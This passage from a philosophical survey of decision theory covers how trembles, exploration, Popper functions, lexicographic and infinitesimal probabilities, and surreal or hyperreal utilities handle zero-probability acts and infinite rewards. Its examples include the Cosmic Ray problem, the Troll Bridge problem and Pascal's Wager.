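Imperfect rationality also doesn't help an agent that knows its choice for some reason other than its own rationality. A reader of Pruss's *More on wagers for the perfectly rational* (2026) imagines learning infallibly, perhaps from God, that one will not take a guaranteed $2. EDT then cannot compare the $2 with the only alternative, a guaranteed $1. Pruss accepts that this is a serious problem if the choice is deterministic. If it isn't, Pruss thinks the story is incoherent, because the information and the choice would have to explain each other.

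### Trembles and exploration

A tremble is a small probability that the agent does something other than what it intends. To use trembles to score acts, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a small positive number e. Assume that the agent does what it intends with probability 1 − e, and otherwise picks one of its n available acts at random, with equal chances.
2. Every act now has a probability of at least e/n, so compute each act's expected utility with the usual ratio.
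3. Let e go to zero, and see what number each score approaches.
4. Choose the act whose score approaches the highest number.

In Pruss's case, suppose the agent intends to leave the coin fair. It loads the coin by accident with probability e/2, and it loads the coin and gets heads with probability e/2 × ¼ = e/8. The probability of heads given loading is therefore (e/8)/(e/2) = ¼. Because e cancels, loading is worth $2 however small e is, so the agent has a reason to leave the coin fair.

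This calculation only needs the agent to *believe* that it might slip. In exploration, which is common in machine learning, the agent really does act at random some of the time and learns from what happens. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. (A related rule, for agents that reason by proof, is to take any act that the agent can prove it will not take.)

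*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) applies exploration to agents with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what they already know. Such an agent might have its own source code but not yet have worked out what the code will do. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or refute them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the claims and the prices serve as probabilities.

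Garrabrant's agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, using the market's estimate of what each choice would pay. A trader who starts with most of the money can bet that taking the $10 would pay badly. The bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The low estimate leads the agent to do that, so the trader loses nothing, and the same thing can happen in every later round. If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the $10, and the false bets lose money. The agent then ends up choosing the $10 in all but a proportion e of the rounds. Here e stays fixed, and the agent's estimates converge over many rounds.

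Real exploration can be dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) lists acts that an agent should not try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when already near the ground. Even rare exploration becomes likely over enough decisions. For example, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of exploring at each decision has about a 63% chance of exploring at least once in its first million decisions.

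A commenter under *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent could learn mostly from exploration done by simpler agents like itself, which it could simulate. But the standard design still explores infinitely often, so it would eventually fall into any trap that its exploration could reach. The post suggests instead that agents explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, and ask a human when an act might be irreversible.

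That alternative handles extreme punishments badly. The post describes a problem that Leike and Hutter found for AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment. If AIXI initially assigns a high enough probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a certain sequence of acts leads to hell, it will follow that sequence forever and never learn whether the threat was real. Random exploration would let AIXI discover that the threat was empty, but would send it to hell if the threat was real.

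### Whether the limit depends on the tremble

People who discuss this method online disagree about how much the details matter. Some consider it routine, like taking a derivative, where one lets the divisor approach zero instead of dividing by zero. They think the answer probably doesn't depend on the kind of noise.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (Taylor 2018) supports this assumption in a simple case. The paper's agent asks an oracle for conditional probabilities, including probabilities given its own acts. The oracle's answers must be limits of correct answers from cases where nothing relevant has probability zero. An agent certain to take the $5 could otherwise believe anything about taking the $10, but if it has even a slight chance of taking the $10, its estimate must be correct. Jessica Taylor proves that an agent using such an oracle always takes the $10. The approach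 resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which tests whether players would keep to their strategies if small mistakes were possible.

With three acts, the method can fail. Taylor splits the decision into two stages. In an example from the comments, the first stage chooses between an outcome worth 0 and passing control to the second stage, which chooses between ½ and 1. The first stage should pass control and the second should choose 1. But suppose the trembles are correlated, so that in the rare cases where the second stage chooses 1, the first stage has usually chosen 0. If, for illustration, the first stage chooses 0 in three-quarters of those cases, then choosing 1 has a conditional value of only ¼, so the second stage chooses ½. The correlation can stay the same as the trembles shrink, so the possibility that the first stage chooses 0 still affects the second stage's choice,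 even though its probability is zero in the limit.

Infinite rewards make the dependence on the procedure more extreme. In a constructed example, act A yields nothing, while act B yields an infinite reward in state s and loses a finite number of units, M, in any other state. The agent intends to do A and initially gives both B and s a probability of zero.

Suppose only the act trembles, so that P(B) = e while s keeps a probability of zero. Then P(B and s) = 0, and under the zero convention

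V(B) = 0 × ∞ + 1 × (−M) = −M.

Alternatively, suppose the agent allows for error about the state as well, and gives s an independent probability of e. Then P(B and s) = e², so P(s | B) = e²/e = e, and

V(B) = e × ∞ − (1 − e)M = ∞.

This holds for every positive e, so the limit is also infinite. The agent should therefore reject B if only its act trembles and choose B if the state trembles too. Both procedures lead to the same probabilities in the limit, where B, s, and s given B all have probability zero, so the agent's original beliefs don't determine which procedure is correct.

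One could try to remove the discrepancy by taking the limit of the conditional probabilities before multiplying by the utilities. This gives −M in both cases, but only because it brings back 0 × ∞ and relies on the convention that this product is 0. A finite reward R avoids this particular problem, since eR − (1 − e)M approaches −M as e approaches 0.

Even with finite stakes, B's score depends on the kind of tremble. If P(B and s) is a fixed fraction c of P(B), then P(s | B) stays at c as P(B) shrinks, and B's score stays at cR − (1 − c)M, which ranges from −M to R depending on c. The value of c depends on how the state is related to the slip, which in practice usually has a cause.

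### The Cosmic Ray problem

In the Cosmic Ray problem, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then strong evidence of damage, which has many bad consequences. EDT therefore assigns going right a low expected utility, even if the right path is good. This estimate can be accurate as a prediction, because the agent does go right only when damaged. The low estimate also keeps a healthy agent on the left, so it never observes what would happen if it went right while healthy.

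In an early version of the case, Soares and Fallenstein note that if the agent takes the better act, it would pay a significant sum to be reset. They conclude that undefined probabilities are only part of EDT's difficulty, because even well-defined probabilities can include correlations that come from possible causes of the act and are irrelevant to whether to choose it. Demski and Garrabrant agree that adding uncertainty doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable.

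Exploration can help, because a healthy agent will then sometimes go right. But it has to be frequent enough. In a constructed version, going left is worth 0, going right is worth 10 to a healthy agent, and damage costs 1,000. Let r be the probability that a ray sends the agent right, and let e be the probability that a healthy agent goes right by exploring. Given that the agent goes right, the chance of damage is r/(r + e), so

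V(right) = 10 − 1,000 × r/(r + e).

This is positive only if e is more than 99 times r. If r stays fixed while e goes to zero, the score goes to −990. If e stays fixed while r goes to zero, it goes to 10, and if the two stay equal as they shrink, it stays at −490. If damage had an infinite cost, the score would be −∞ for every positive r, no matter how much the agent explored.

One defense of EDT's low score comes from *Dutch-Booking CDT*, where Abram Demski argues that an agent whose causal estimates differ from its evidential ones can lose money on a pair of bets. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, objects with a version of the Cosmic Ray problem in which going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a ray subtracts another 1,000. CDT scores going right at −10, and EDT scores it at −1,010.

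Demski replies with a case in which the ray has a probability of one in a million and exploration only one in a billion. Before deciding, the agent spends a millionth of a unit on a bet that pays 2 units if the agent goes right and a ray has hit it. While deciding, a CDT agent no longer treats going right as evidence of a ray, so it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. It therefore loses nine-tenths of a millionth of a unit, whatever happens.

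This is a good reason to trust EDT's estimate as a *prediction*. It is a weaker reason to use the estimate as a guide to what a healthy agent should do, since the agent's own avoidance of the right path is what makes the prediction accurate. Demski also limits the argument to acts with positive probability, and the amount the agent can lose shrinks in proportion to that probability. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, has a different answer, which attaches an imaginary infinite reward to acts that contradict a hypothesis's predictions.)

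A bad act can also look attractive because only a faulty agent would do it. Pruss describes two wagers on a fair coin:

| | Pays on | If the agent is perfectly rational | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wager | heads | $1 | $3 |
| Second wager | tails | $2 | $1 |

An agent that is 99% sure of its perfect rationality should take the second wager. But if taking the second is the rational choice, anyone who takes the first is not perfectly rational and can expect half of $3, or $1.50. The second is worth at most $1, so EDT favours the first wager.

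In a comment, Pruss imagines 200 agents facing this choice, all but two of them perfectly rational. Their expected total is $102 if they all take the first wager and $199 if they all take the second, so it is hard to believe that the first is the rational choice. Yet one can extend the example to show that an EDT agent could settle on it. If rational agents take the first wager, anyone who takes the second is presumably not rational and can expect only 50 cents, less than the 51 cents that the first wager pays on average.

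### When exploring differs from choosing

The natural response to the Cosmic Ray problem is to require trembles that have nothing to do with damage, such as those produced by a random number generator that is independent of everything else. But this independence causes trouble when someone is trying to predict the agent.

Garrabrant considers a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent does and so cannot tell when it will explore. The agent keeps the bill it takes, $5 or $10, and also gets a much larger reward for being predictably likely to take the $5. Suppose, for illustration, that this reward is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take the $5. When the agent explores, the prediction is already fixed, so taking the $10 always earns it $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and ends up with little more than $10 per round. If it had reliably taken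 the $5, it would have received nearly $105.

EDT normally does well in such problems because it treats the act as evidence about the prediction. Exploration removes that evidence, and EDT then behaves like CDT. Garrabrant finds that, for the same reason, an exploring EDT agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If the predictor can foresee the exploration, the correlation returns and the agent learns to take the $5.

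An accidental act can also have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single theft that results from exploration might go unpunished, but an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

The Troll Bridge problem deliberately makes crossing a bridge as exploration turn out differently from crossing it for other reasons. Crossing is normally worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5, but if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that has crossed only by exploring will conclude that crossing is always a disaster. *Musings on Exploration* calls this test unfair, since someone could design a similar trap for almost any method of exploration, and randomised experiments are one of the main ways to learn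 what causes what.

The post's more general objection is that dividing by small probabilities magnifies errors. Suppose an agent's estimate of P(B and s) is wrong by one in a million. The resulting error in P(s | B) is one in a thousand if P(B) is one in a thousand, but one in ten if P(B) is one in a hundred thousand. Letting e go to zero is therefore safe only if the errors in the agent's other estimates shrink faster than e. If s carries an infinite reward, any error that makes P(B and s) positive makes B's score infinite.

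Gurkenglas, a commenter under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), suggests giving each act a positive probability smaller than any positive real number, so that the arithmetic works but the agent never explores. Garrabrant replies that this is still exploration. The agent has a private source of randomness that, by assumption, affects nothing else, and conditioning on its result is much like changing the act from outside. This implicitly introduces a causal counterfactual, and it leads to bad choices if the environment responds to what the agent would do when exploring.

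Garrabrant also describes a game of matching pennies. The agent wins if its coin matches Omega's, and Omega can predict the agent's probability of choosing heads but not the choice itself. If that probability is below a half, Omega chooses heads, and otherwise Omega chooses tails. Suppose the agent intends to play tails and plays heads only when it trembles. Omega then chooses heads, so playing heads always wins. If the agent switches to heads, Omega switches to tails, and playing tails always wins. Each score is correct for a rare slip, but no probability of playing heads lets the agent win more than half the time. Gurkenglas solves this by treating each probability of playing heads as a separate option, so the agent can choose a half.

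### Trembles over whole policies

The version of UDT that conditions on the policy cannot score a policy with probability zero, but trembles can solve this problem too. In this constructed extension, the agent adopts its intended policy with probability 1 − e and otherwise picks a policy at random before it observes anything. Each of the 1,024 policies for ten observations then has a probability of at least e/1,024, so UDT can score them all.

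The remedy fails if there are infinitely many observations, because then the policies cannot all have positive probability. Letting the agent slip independently at each observation doesn't help. If it has a chance e of breaking its plan each time, the chance that it follows the plan for n observations is (1 − e)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so even the intended policy has probability zero.

Even when there are only a few policies, UDT's recommendation can depend on whether a predictor can foresee the tremble. In counterfactual mugging, the case that best distinguishes UDT from EDT, UDT usually recommends paying Omega $100. Suppose the agent intends to pay but has a small chance of adopting the policy of refusing. If Omega can see which policy the agent actually has, paying is still worth $4,950 and refusing $0. If Omega sees only the intention, an agent that ends up refusing still receives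 $10,000 on heads and loses nothing on tails. Refusing is then worth $5,000, so UDT recommends it. UDT also recommends refusing if the agent intends to refuse and Omega sees only that intention, because paying is then worth −$50 and refusing $0.

In Transparent Newcomb, the effect of a tremble also depends on when it happens. If a perfect predictor foresees the tremble, seeing a full box and taking both still has probability zero. If the tremble comes after the prediction, the event has positive probability and EDT can condition on it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses a noisy version of this problem.

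Trembles over policies don't help with observations that have probability zero for reasons unrelated to the agent. On the dartboard screen, UDT still ties the always-correct policy with the one that errs only at q. One could also perturb the world by giving q a small probability e. If a correct answer earns one unit, the always-correct policy is then better by e units. This difference goes to zero as e does, so an agent that compares limits still finds a tie. An agent that checks which policy is better for every sufficiently small e prefers the always-correct policy, and so respects dominance in this case. But only countably many points can have positive probability at once, and the board has uncountably many. If the reward at q is infinite, the score contains e × ∞, and UDT gives full weight to a reward that it would ignore under the convention that 0 × ∞ = 0.

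Finally, an agent that scores its *intentions* runs into Hájek's problem again. Suppose one policy brings an infinite reward for certain and another brings 10 units. Conditional on the policy the agent actually follows, the scores are ∞ and 10. But if the agent intends to follow the second and has a chance e/2 of slipping into the first, its intention is worth e/2 × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite. The two intentions therefore tie for every positive e, even though the first is worth infinitely more without trembles. If a third policy brings an infinite loss, every intention has some chance of both extremes, so its score is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

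## Using infinitesimals and conditional probabilities that need no division

Trembles make EDT's ratio well defined, but the resulting score can depend on how the trembles shrink. Three other proposals change the mathematics of probability instead of the agent. Primitive conditional probabilities let EDT condition on a null event without dividing by zero. Lexicographic probabilities rank null events below ordinary ones and use the null events to break ties. Infinitesimal probabilities are positive but smaller than every positive real number, so they give null events a little weight. If infinite utilities also obey ordinary arithmetic, a definite product replaces 0 × ∞, but its size depends on numbers that are hard to justify.

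### Conditional probability without a ratio

Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, takes an example from Hájek in which someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. Given that the point is on the equator, how likely is it to be in the Western hemisphere? The natural answer is a half, but the equator has no area, so the ratio that usually defines conditional probability is 0/0.

One way out is to reverse the order of definition. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, starts with a value of P(B | A) for every event B and every event A that is not impossible. In Weisberg's version it obeys three rules:

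1. For any fixed A, the probabilities given A follow the ordinary rules of probability.
2. P(A | A) = 1.
3. P(B and C | A) = P(B | A and C) × P(C | A).

The unconditional probability of an event is then its probability given Ω, the event that covers every possibility. Putting Ω in place of A in the third rule gives P(B and C) = P(B | C) × P(C). If P(C) is positive, dividing by it gives the usual ratio for P(B | C). If P(C) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(B | C) × 0, which is true whatever P(B | C) is.

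EDT can now score acts the agent is certain not to do. In Pruss's example, an agent certain it will leave the coin fair can still assign heads a probability of ¼ given loading, and so value loading at $2. But the rules don't require ¼. They also allow a probability of 1, in which case the agent would value loading at $5, more than the $3 it expects from a fair coin. The agent has to get the right number from knowledge of how the coin works. Shrinking trembles are one way to fill in the missing values, but different trembles can lead to different Popper functions.

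The rules do supply the answer for some null observations. Suppose the screen shows that the dart landed at point q. If q is in the left half of the board, the probability of "left" given q must be 1. EDT therefore answers correctly on every throw, which it could not do with the ratio.

UDT gains nothing here. It still gives the reading its prior weight of zero, so the tie between the always-correct policy and the one that errs only at q remains. (Popper functions do help the version of UDT that conditions on the policy, since it can now score a policy the agent is certain not to follow. But the reading q still has probability zero given any policy.)

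With a predictor, this difference can lead EDT and UDT to recommend opposite actions. In a constructed case, an agent that sees q can press a button for a reward R. At every other reading, a perfectly reliable predictor gives the agent one unit, but only if the agent would not press at q. Once q has appeared, the predictor gives nothing either way, so EDT presses. UDT scores the policy of pressing at 0 × R and the policy of not pressing at 1. If R is finite, or if R is infinite and the agent uses the zero convention, UDT does not press. The probabilities conditional on q cannot change this, because they don't appear in UDT's sum.

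### Ranking null events

Lexicographic probability gives the agent a list of probability measures, μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, instead of one. The agent compares two acts by their expected utility under μ₀. If they tie, it compares them under μ₁ and continues down the list until it finds a difference, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter at which they differ.

In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) suggests thinking of the measures as a series of hypotheses. The agent relies on μ₀ until it observes something that has probability zero under μ₀. It then switches to the next measure under which the observation has positive probability, and conditions that measure on the observation in the usual way.

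Ranking acts by expected utility under one measure, and using a second measure to break ties, answers the dominance objection. Suppose act A pays 100 if the dart hits the exact centre and 5 otherwise, while act B always pays 5. Let μ₀ be the ordinary measure on the board and let μ₁ give the centre probability 1. Both acts have expected utility 5 under μ₀, but under μ₁ A has 100 and B has 5, so A is preferred. This preference violates Continuity, for the same reason Kosonen gives against using dominance as a tie-breaker.

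Lexicographic probabilities can also express preferences that Popper functions cannot. In one of Halpern's examples, μ₀ gives each of two states a probability of ½, and μ₁ gives the first state a probability of 1. The agent treats the first state as more likely, but by less than any positive real number. It therefore prefers a bet that pays 1 in the first state to one that pays 1 in the second, but switches if the second bet pays any more than 1, such as 1.001.

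In the screen example, a measure concentrated at q gives UDT a reason to answer correctly there. Covering every possible reading takes a far longer list of measures. For the points between 0 and 1, Halpern describes a list that starts with the uniform measure, followed by a separate measure for each point. The points are taken in a well-ordering, which means that every non-empty set of them has an earliest member.

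If we replace the dartboard with a line of this kind, UDT ranks the always-correct policy above every policy that makes an error. Its comparisons between flawed policies are less sensible. If two policies differ only at null readings, UDT ranks them by the earliest point at which they differ, so a policy that errs at one early point ranks below one that errs at a million later points. We also have no basis in the dart problem for choosing which points come early.

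Under the lexicographic rule, a finite payoff in a null state also never outweighs an ordinary loss. Suppose a bet loses one unit unless the dart hits the exact centre, in which case it pays R. The bet scores (−1, R) and refusing scores (0, 0), so the agent refuses for any finite R.

If R is infinite, the lists alone do not determine whether to take the bet. Writing the bet's score as −1 followed by ∞ and comparing the first entries assumes that an infinite payoff in the second rank cannot affect the first, which is the point in dispute. The agent needs a rule for multiplying a probability from one rank by a utility from another.

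*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) uses a number system with a suitable rule. Its values are sums of powers of an infinitesimal ε. Ordinary amounts are multiples of ε⁰, which is 1. Multiples of ε are smaller than any positive ordinary amount, and multiples of ε² are smaller still. To multiply two powers, one adds their exponents.

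Suppose the null event has infinitesimal probability ε and its payoff is k/ε, where k is a positive real number. The product of the two is k, which is finite and can be weighed against the loss of one unit. If the payoff were 1/ε², the product would be 1/ε, which outweighs any finite loss.

Pedersen and Alexander prove that expected utilities in such a system can represent any complete set of preferences that meets a coherence condition. Roughly, the exchanges an agent is willing to make must never add up to a clear loss. Their theorem assumes neither bounded utility nor Continuity, but its bets pay only real-number amounts, so it does not cover using the system for infinite prizes.

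### Infinitesimal probabilities

Weisberg sketches Abraham Robinson's argument that there are number systems with infinitesimals. Robinson starts with the theory of the real numbers and adds a new name, H, and, for each real number *a*, the statement that H is greater than *a*. Any finite selection of these statements can be true together, because some real number is large enough to satisfy them. The compactness theorem of logic then implies that there is a system in which they are all true. In that system, H is infinite and 1/H is infinitesimal. The hyperreal numbers are one such system.

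In the screen example, suppose the reading q has probability 1/H. EDT can divide by 1/H, so it can condition on q using the ordinary ratio. UDT now gives q some weight, so the always-correct policy scores 1/H higher than the policy that errs at q. In the dominance example, act A also beats act B, because A's score is 5(1 − 1/H) + 100/H = 5 + 95/H.

If every payoff is finite, an infinitesimal probability works much like a lower place on a lexicographic list. Halpern suggests reading the pair μ₀, μ₁ as roughly μ₀ + εμ₁ for an infinitesimal ε, and proves that the two approaches are equivalent for ranking real-valued bets when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities are more general. Even then, according to *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016), one can order their values lexicographically, which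 suggests a way to rank null events in decision theory.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) uses an example to show what it would mean for someone to have an infinitesimal degree of confidence. Rene can have a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number and a prize of $10. Rene would rather have the ticket than not, but would not pay any amount of money for it. If Rene values money linearly, the ticket's expected utility is positive but smaller than that of any sum of money, so Rene's probability of winning must be infinitesimal. This makes the idea intelligible, but a lexicographic ranking would explain Rene's behaviour just as well. The two accounts differ in the choices they predict only when the prize is infinite.

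### Infinite utilities that obey ordinary arithmetic

Hájek's tie arises because adding one to the symbol ∞ or halving it leaves it unchanged. Infinite cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, have the same defect. Infinite ordinals, which describe positions in a sequence, avoid it in some cases, but their sum can depend on the order in which they are added.

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which John Conway invented. A surreal number consists of a left set and a right set of earlier numbers, and it lies between them. If the left set contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on and the right set is empty, the number is ω, which is greater than every whole number. If the left set contains only 0 and the right set contains 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the number is 1/ω. Surreal numbers can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided (except by zero) under the familiar laws. So ω + 1 cannot equal ω, because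 subtracting ω from both sides would give 1 = 0.

Three of their gambles on a fair coin each pay an infinite reward on heads, and pay 0, 10,000 and −10,000 respectively on tails. If the infinite reward has utility ∞, all three tie. If it has the surreal utility ω, they are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the agent prefers the one that pays 10,000 on tails. A gamble with a 90% chance of ω and a 10% chance of −ω is worth 0.8ω, whereas using ∞ would give the undefined ∞ − ∞. Hájek's tie also disappears, because half of ω is less than ω.

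Chen and Rubio also prove a representation theorem for gambles with finitely many outcomes. It keeps a version of Continuity, but allows the probabilities that mix two gambles to be surreal. For example, a 1/ω chance of salvation worth ω can be as good as one unit of utility for certain. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) gives another set of axioms for a theory in which probabilities can be infinitesimal and utilities can be infinite or infinitesimal.

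*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses hyperreal numbers, each represented by a sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord also calls ω, though it is not the surreal ω. Adding 1 to every entry gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is larger at every position, so ω + 1 is greater than ω.

Ord applies this to goods that arrive in infinitely many finite parts. A life with one unit of utility every day forever is worth ω, because its running totals are 1, 2, 3, and so on. If the one unit a day starts on the second day instead, the life is worth ω − 1. A life with two units every day is worth 2ω. A chance p of a reward worth kω is worth pkω.

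The method can also value gambles whose prizes are all finite. For the St. Petersburg game, Ord adds the contributions in order of prize size and gets log₂ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω. Adding them flip by flip would give ω instead, so the method has to specify an order. The method can value eternal bliss that consists of endless good days by summing them, but it does not determine the value of an indivisible infinite reward, such as a single infinitely good moment.

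Some people may not want to rank salvation plus a dollar above salvation alone. Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* says that he seems to need a reward that no addition improves but that is worth less when it is less likely, and that such a reward looks impossible.

A rule in Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* comes close to this. Lehmann allows infinite and infinitesimal utilities but has the agent ignore differences that are infinitesimal in proportion to the amounts involved. For positive x and y, x is better than y only if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. If H is infinite, H + 1 is larger than H, but the agent is indifferent between them because the proportional difference, 1/(H + 1), is infinitesimal. The agent prefers H to H/2 because the proportional difference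 is ½.

Lehmann illustrates the rule with two lotteries that offer the same chance of a holiday in Hawaii. One of them also gives the losers a free magazine. Lehmann argues that someone focused on the holiday can be indifferent between the lotteries without being irrational, even though they would prefer the magazine to nothing.

Under Lehmann's rule, however, the agent can ignore dominance. Chen and Rubio's gambles worth 0.5ω and 0.5ω + 5,000 tie again. Acts A and B in the dartboard example also tie, because 95/H is negligible next to 5. An agent that needs infinitesimal probabilities to break ties should therefore not use this rule.

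### An infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward

With both kinds of number available, the product that caused the trouble is easy to calculate. If a reward worth kH has probability 1/H, then

(1/H) × kH = k.

The infinite and infinitesimal factors cancel. The reward adds exactly k units to the score, where k can be any positive real number.

In the constructed version of Pascal's Wager used earlier, a religious life was worth 9 units if God does not exist, and an irreligious life was worth 10 in either case. Suppose that God's existence has probability 1/H and salvation is worth kH. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of k + 9(1 − 1/H), while refusing has an expected utility of 10. The agent should wager if k is 2 and refuse if k is ½. If k is 1, refusing is better by 9/H.

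The *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* make a similar calculation with k equal to 1 and conclude that wagering need not be best. If the probability falls to 1/H² while salvation is still worth kH, the product is k/H, which is infinitesimal for any real k, so the agent refuses. If the probability is 1/√H, the product is infinite and the agent wagers. Hájek and Jackson report that Wenmackers (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal’s Wager?*, namely that the Wager generally succeeds more easily the larger the infinite utility is compared with the infinitesimal probability.

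We can use the same cancellation to choose between several infinite rewards. Chen and Rubio describe an agent who assigns a probability of 0.5 to Zeus existing and 0.1 to Apollo existing. Zeus gives his followers an infinite reward and everyone else an equally large punishment. Apollo gives atheists a reward infinitely larger than Zeus's, so atheism is the best choice. But if the probability of Apollo existing falls to the reciprocal of his reward, that reward adds only one unit to atheism's expected utility, and following Zeus becomes the best choice.

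UDT's advice in the button example now also depends on k. If q has probability 1/H and pressing the button brings kH, pressing scores k and not pressing scores 1 − 1/H, so UDT presses if k is at least 1. EDT presses whatever k is, because it has already conditioned on q. With infinitesimal probabilities, the two theories therefore agree for some rewards and disagree for others, whereas with Popper functions and the zero convention they disagree for all rewards.

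### Whether the choice of infinitesimal is arbitrary

This raises the question of why q should have probability 1/H instead of 2/H or 1/H². The choice makes little difference with finite payoffs, since each value would break the tie at q in the same direction, but it can reverse the recommendation when a payoff is infinite.

*Infinity in Pascal's Wager* argues that if there is only a single absorbing infinity and its infinitesimal counterpart, no finite number is a satisfactory value for their product. This is because an infinite set can be divided into infinitely many sets with one member each, or two, or any other number. Hyperreal and surreal numbers avoid this problem by distinguishing many infinities, but the paper objects that there is then no reason to prefer one assignment of values to another.

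Pruss makes a related objection to infinitesimal probabilities in general. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) reports his view that there is "no rational reason to choose a particular infinitesimal" as an event's probability. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (Bottazzi and Katz, 2020) describes in detail one of his arguments, which compares two spinning pointers. A plain spinner stops at a random angle. A doubling spinner does the same but then doubles the angle, starting again from zero after a full turn. Both spread their results evenly around the circle.

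Suppose the plain spinner has an infinitesimal probability α of stopping at any given angle. The doubling spinner can reach a final angle of 90 degrees from either 45 or 225 degrees, so its probability of ending there is 2α. Knowing that a process is uniform is therefore not enough to determine the infinitesimal probability of each outcome. Now suppose a bet pays 1/α units if the spinner ends at 90 degrees. Its expected value is one unit with the plain spinner and two with the doubling spinner. An agent charged 1.5 units to bet should do so only on the doubling spinner, even though ordinary probability theory treats the spinners as identical.

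Bottazzi and Katz reply that Pruss has chosen the wrong model. They represent the circle by 2n equally spaced points, where n is an infinite whole number, so the plain spinner lands on each point with probability 1/(2n). For the doubling spinner, they use 4n points before the doubling, each with probability 1/(4n). Two of these end up at each final point, so its probability is 2/(4n) = 1/(2n), the same as for the plain spinner.

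This reply shows that the difference between the spinners is avoidable, but it does not determine n. Suppose the prize for hitting a given point is worth 2n units. The bet is then worth one unit on a circle of 2n points and half a unit on a circle of 4n points. Requiring more symmetry narrows the choice. Bottazzi and Katz note that if n is the factorial of an infinite whole number, the probabilities stay the same under rotation by any rational angle, but there are infinitely many such n.

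Pruss also proves that for any hyperreal probability measure there are uncountably many others that lead to the same preferences. Bottazzi and Katz reply that these others are all "external", meaning that the principle that carries facts about real numbers over to hyperreal ones does not apply to them. They think a good model should use only internal measures. This is a reasonable mathematical standard, but an agent cannot use it to work out how likely a particular point is compared with the value of an infinite prize.

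Ord raises a version of the question when he asks why ω should be the unit for measuring infinite value. One possible reply is that the choice is a convention, like the choice of which platinum rod defined the metre. This is true of the unit itself. If H equals 2J and we use J as the unit, the probability 1/H becomes 1/(2J) and the reward kH becomes 2kJ, so their product is still k. But k measures how the probability compares with the reward, and a convention about units can't settle that.

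Chen and Rubio would say that k comes from the agent's own beliefs and preferences, as probabilities and utilities usually do. Their example is Blaise, who has a ticket that may bring salvation and at first would not sell it at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is fake, Blaise would sell it at some price but would not give it away. If that price is worth three units and Blaise values salvation at ω, then Blaise's probability that the ticket is genuine is about 3/ω, so we can infer k from the selling price.

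This gives k a meaning, but it does not determine whether Blaise's price should be three units or three hundred. The evidence would also have to be infinitely strong to take Blaise from a positive real probability to an infinitesimal one. Ordinary updating multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a number that reflects the strength of the evidence, and if the original odds and that number are both positive and real, so are the new odds.

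Ord also suggests a way to assign infinitesimals to the outcomes of physical processes. To find the probability that every toss in an endless series lands heads, he calculates the chance that no tails has appeared by time *t*, then sets *t* to ω. Starting one toss later doubles the result. That seems right if one fewer toss has to land heads, but it means that a short delay doubles the value of a ticket with a suitable infinite prize. The calculation also needs a starting point and a unit for time, for which Ord proposes the Big Bang and the Planck time.

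A more cautious approach is to avoid picking a single infinitesimal. Some of Ord's infinite sums depend on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreals. Ord counts a claim about these sums as determinately true only if it holds for every choice. Pruss likewise suggests that using a family of hyperreal probability functions might escape the objection.

In the screen example, an agent could similarly act on a preference only if it holds for every infinitesimal probability that q might reasonably have. UDT can then recommend the always-correct policy over the one that errs at q, because the always-correct policy is better for every such probability. But UDT gives no recommendation on whether to press the button for an infinite reward if some of these probabilities make the reward worth more than one unit and others make it worth less. EDT can still recommend pressing after q has appeared,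 because conditioning on q cancels its probability. EDT loses this advantage with the dart ticket, because the agent has to choose before the throw. Both theories then have to weight the infinite prize by the probability of hitting the exact centre, and neither can rank the ticket against a guaranteed 10 units without more information about k.

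## Replacing conditional probability with logical consequence

With infinitesimals or Popper functions, EDT still evaluates an act by how likely each outcome is given that act, but the numbers available for those probabilities change. Proof-based UDT instead treats the agent and its world as computer programs, and the agent tries to prove what the world program would return for each act. This calculation doesn't use the probability of the act, so it avoids dividing by zero when that probability is zero.

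### Choosing an act by proof

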